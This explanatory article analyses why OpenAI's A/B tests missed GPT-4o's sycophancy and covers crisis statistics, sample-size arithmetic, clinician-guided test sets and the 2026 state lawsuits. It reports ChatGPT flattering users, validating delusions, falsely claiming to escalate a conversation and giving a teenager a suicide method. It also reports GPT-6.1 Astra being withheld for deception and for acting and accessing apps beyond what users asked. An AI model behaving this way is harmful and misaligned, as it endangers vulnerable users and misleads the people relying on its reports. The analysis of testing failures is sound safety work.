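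Two changes that each look harmless can together push a model towards flattery. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 2 points above the honest one. If the first change gives the thumbs signal a quarter of the total weight, the honest answer still wins, by 0.75 to 0.5. If the second change halves the honest answer's lead on the main signal, the honest answer still wins as long as the thumbs signal isn't used. A team that tested the changes one at a time would therefore approve both, but with both in place the honest answer loses, by 0.375 to 0.5.

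*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that engineers made many versions of the update and kept a handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. In an A/B test, a version known internally as HH stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

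OpenAI's A/B tests were a weak check on the training because they used much the same measures. The tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A model trained to earn more approval should do well on a test of approval, whether or not it has become more useful.

OpenAI also asks experienced staff to talk to each new model, which it calls a "vibe check". OpenAI says some testers felt the model was slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in these sessions. Employees told the Times, however, that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and keep them talking, and had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, the company released HH because of the good results with users. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, although its competitor Anthropic had developed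 one in 2022.

ChatGPT's most vocal users quickly complained that it called them geniuses. It also told someone who mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" that the idea had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

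The rollback restored GG, a version from late March. Like the update it replaced, GG had good overall scores and a known fault. OpenAI called its behaviour more balanced, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, had posted that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, were too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company didn't want to go back further because GG had brought gains in maths, science and coding.

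### What is documented and what is alleged

The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The chatbot told a woman in Maine that she could talk to spirits in another dimension, and told an accountant in New York that he was living in a simulated reality.

Adam Raine, a teenager in California, began talking to GPT-4o about suicide in March 2025 and took his own life in April. The chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family, and its last messages included instructions for a method. His parents sued in August. OpenAI then acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

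*Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analyses more than a million words from another case, in which ChatGPT encouraged Allan Brooks for nearly a month to believe that the world's fate was in his hands. Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag the chatbot's messages to Brooks. When Brooks told the chatbot to report the matter to OpenAI, it falsely assured him that it was escalating the conversation.

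There are records of what the chatbot wrote, and OpenAI has admitted that the April update was sycophantic. The claims that the chatbot caused a particular death or breakdown, and that OpenAI misled people about the risks, are matters for the lawsuits.

The 50 cases are also not a count of people harmed by the April update. HH was available for about five days, while the cases came from a much longer period. Raine's conversations about suicide began before HH was released, and Brooks's crisis was in May, after the rollback. If sycophancy contributed, versions such as GG are at least as relevant.

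The cases have no comparison group either. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so some will have a crisis while using it however it behaves. Others may have been heading for a crisis, and the chatbot may have made it worse or brought it on sooner. A list of cases isn't enough to tell these possibilities apart. It also doesn't show how many people were affected, because reporters hear about only some of them.

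An earlier study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used it more. Either way, these people would count as the best results in an A/B test that measures success by frequent use. The researchers considered reminders to take a break, but some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and the idea was set aside for months.

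### How many users show signs of a crisis

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how often conversations show signs of serious distress. The figures below come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025):

| Possible signs of | Share of users in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or thoughts | 0.15% | 0.05% |
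| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users by then, so 0.07 per cent is 560,000 people and 0.15 per cent is 1.2 million. The share of messages is smaller in every row, because even someone in distress sends many ordinary messages. Instagram's figures for harm per view and harm per user differ for a similar reason. In the suicide row, the definitions also differ, as the figure for users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. Some people appear in more than one row, so the rows can't be added up.

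These estimates measure distress among users, not harm caused by the model. Someone who describes a suicide plan and gets good advice counts the same as someone the chatbot encourages. The estimates date from after OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default, so they can't show whether signs of distress were more common in April. The company warns that the estimates may change substantially as its methods improve.

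These figures give a rough idea of how many people are at risk if a chatbot handles such conversations badly. Altman described the group as a very small percentage of users in mentally fragile states. Mental health professionals told the Times that this may understate the risk, since studies suggest that 5 to 15 per cent of people could be prone to delusional thinking. Both figures could be right, because the 5 to 15 per cent are people who might be susceptible, while the 0.07 per cent are those who showed signs in one week.

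### Why an ordinary A/B test misses this

Suppose 10,000 people try a new version and seven of them have a crisis. If all seven switched from a thumbs-up to a thumbs-down, approval would fall by only 0.07 percentage points, and a slight gain among everyone else would outweigh it. The seven might well keep giving a thumbs-up. Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude found above-average approval where users seemed to have adopted a false belief.

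A company could count crises directly instead. OpenAI wasn't doing so in April 2025. Its investigators looked for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, and it wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. Even if it had been, an ordinary A/B test would probably have been too small. To compare two rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, each version needs roughly

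$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

users. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. If a new version doubles the rate of psychosis or mania from 0.07 to 0.14 per cent, $n$ is about 34,000. Each group would then contain about 24 and 48 cases respectively, assuming that the company finds every case and never raises a false alarm.

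Now suppose the detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of the people who are fine. Among 34,000 users of the old version, it flags about 364 people, 340 of them wrongly. Among the same number of users of the new version, it flags about 387. The difference is 23, but chance alone would typically make the two counts differ by about 27, so the counts can't reliably show the doubling.

| What the test has to detect | Users needed for each version |
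|---|---|
| Share of users returning the next day rises from 50% to 51% | 39,000 |
| Crises double, perfect detector | 34,000 |
| Crises double, 1% false alarms | 357,000 |
| Crises double, 1% false alarms and half the cases missed | 1.4 million |
| Crises rise by a quarter, perfect detector | 403,000 |
| Crises rise by a quarter, 1% false alarms | 5.6 million |

Detecting a doubling of crises with this fairly accurate detector would therefore take a test about ten times as large as the one needed to detect a one-point gain in daily return. OpenAI makes the same point about detectors with a medical comparison. If one person in 10,000 has a disease, even a highly accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

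A company with 500 million weekly users could enroll 357,000 people for each version. But the trial would have to run for weeks, because a case like Brooks's takes that long to develop. It would also expose people to harm. If the new version doubled the rate, about 250 extra people in the trial would show signs of a crisis. That is far fewer than the 350,000 extra people a week who would be affected if the company released the version to all its users, but the company would still want to find the problem some other way before running a trial.

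The October estimates can't fill this gap, even though they cover a huge number of users, because unlike an A/B test, they don't include a second group using a different model at the same time.

### Hard test conversations

Crises are rare, but the worrying behaviour can be common. HH flattered users generally, so a few testers could notice the flattery just by talking to the model. Testing for the behaviour therefore takes far fewer conversations than waiting for the harm to appear.

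OpenAI's remedy goes further by selecting conversations that are likely to produce a bad answer. If one message in 10,000 shows possible signs of psychosis or mania, a company would have to draw about 10 million messages at random to get 1,000 of them. OpenAI instead assembled more than 1,000 difficult conversations on the subject. This works like a tail metric, except that the designers choose the cases by topic and difficulty before the test rather than finding the lowest scores afterwards.

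The company wrote detailed guides to good and bad answers with help from clinicians, trained GPT-5 to follow them, and had software grade the result. The table compares the October 2025 version with the one before it. The third column of figures is calculated from the first two:

| Subject | Acceptable answers, older GPT-5 | Acceptable answers, newer GPT-5 | Fall in bad answers on the test | Estimated fall in real use |
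|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 27% | 92% | 89% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 94% | about 80% |

OpenAI chose the test conversations to be hard and says the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. The 27 per cent score therefore doesn't mean that the older model mishandled three quarters of the people in crisis, and multiplying the newer model's 8 per cent failure rate by 560,000 people wouldn't give the number of victims. The test is good for comparing versions, because with more than 1,000 conversations a jump from 27 to 92 per cent is far too large to be luck.

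How much safer the model became is harder to judge, because OpenAI wrote the guides, trained the model on them and graded it by them. Clinicians found a smaller improvement than the software did. They counted 39 per cent fewer undesired answers from the newer GPT-5 than from GPT-4o in hard mental health conversations, 52 per cent fewer on suicide and 42 per cent fewer on emotional reliance. GPT-4o was probably the worse of the two older models, so one would expect the comparison with it to show a larger improvement. The difference may arise because the clinicians and the software rated different conversations. Clinicians also agreed with each other only 71 to 77 per cent of the time, so a score of 92 per cent measures agreement with OpenAI's guides more than with doctors in general.

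Long conversations need their own tests. Nina Vasan, whose Stanford lab compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o, praised GPT-5's advice but said it couldn't detect harmful patterns that developed over many messages. OpenAI reports over 95 per cent reliability on a new set of difficult long conversations.

A fixed set of conversations also covers only the failures its designers thought of. For example, a set without histories of past chats could miss a model that singled out a few users, as the simulated therapy chatbot did.

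### Behaviour as a reason to block a release

A safety test helps only if a bad result can block a release. Before April 2025, the tests that could block a release at OpenAI mostly concerned malicious users, along with topics such as suicide and health. The company used tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. After the rollback, it promised to consider blocking a release over a model's behaviour, including its personality, even when A/B tests look good and the only evidence of a problem is a proxy measurement or a tester's impression. In October 2025, it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard safety tests for future models.

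OpenAI did stop a release over behaviour in September 2026, when it said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what users had asked, without checking back. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October, and people expected a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). According to Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and the company had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour.

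That is nearly the opposite of the decision in April 2025, when good results with users outweighed the testers' doubts. But GPT-6.1 Astra failed on deception and on overstepping its tasks, which could affect any customer who gives it work to do. The stated reasons did not include sycophancy or users in crisis. It is still unclear whether OpenAI would hold back a popular model because it served 0.07 per cent of users badly.

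OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, places alignment tests and close monitoring at the stage when only the company's own staff use a model. That should catch behaviour that shows up in ordinary work. But few staff are likely to be in a psychotic episode, so this stage can't replace the tests that use difficult conversations.

### Users who miss the old model

GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. It was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October Altman said OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and the company later let customers choose a friendlier personality.

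The same month, Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, he told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and that OpenAI faced its strongest competition yet. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. OpenAI's spokesperson says the company pays attention to whether people return because it shows that ChatGPT is useful. It often does show that, but a growth target of this kind encourages the company to raise the same measure on which HH had done better.

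*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports that 11 language models, including GPT-4o, endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. On 2,000 posts where an online community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 people each described a real conflict from their own lives to a chatbot that either endorsed what they had done or didn't. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot were about 25 per cent more convinced that they were right and about 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship. In the other two, people imagined themselves in someone else's conflict, and the effects were larger. People rated the sycophantic answers 9 to 15 per cent higher in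 quality and were 13 per cent more likely to say they would use the chatbot again.

A company that ran this as an A/B test and looked only at ratings and return visits would choose the sycophantic version, as OpenAI did with HH. If it also asked people whether they planned to apologise, it would detect the harm with only 800 participants. Cheng and colleagues found the effects across different kinds of people, so this milder harm shows up in an average if someone measures it. Detecting severe harm to a few users requires a much larger sample or a different test.

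These results warrant caution because all the participants were in the United States, each outcome followed a single reply or short chat, and the researchers mostly measured intentions. There was also no neutral version, because people tended to read neutral answers as agreement. The experiments can't show how much a sycophantic chatbot contributes to a psychotic episode.

### The lawsuits of October 2026

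On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts under consumer protection law. Florida was the first state to sue, in June, and the company also faces dozens of private suits. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the states allege that OpenAI engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. Arizona also alleges that it sometimes discouraged teenagers from confiding in their parents. Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant* notes that the courts have not yet considered these allegations.

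The claim that OpenAI engineered GPT-4o to exploit people's trust goes further than the public record. OpenAI trained the model on approval and released a version that its own testers had doubts about. But OpenAI says it misread its tests, which is different from setting out to exploit people. The lawsuits may bring out internal documents that settle the point.

OpenAI now searches conversations for signs of suicide and self-harm, and people have to review what the software finds. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with millions of messages. False alarms are probably part of the problem. With 800 million weekly users, a detector that wrongly flagged 1 per cent would flag about 8 million people who were fine, along with the 560,000 who showed signs of psychosis or mania.

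The company introduced a version for teenagers in August 2026, with extra safeguards and parental controls. Common Sense Media, a child safety group, called it an unacceptable risk after testing it and finding failures in five areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report that the alerts for parents didn't work as intended.

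OpenAI replied to the states by pointing to these protections and to figures on typical use. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) quotes the company as saying that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that they spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on it. Both figures may be right, but the suits are about the teenagers who use it differently. If 99 teenagers spent 12 minutes a day on ChatGPT and one spent five hours, the average would still be just under 15 minutes.
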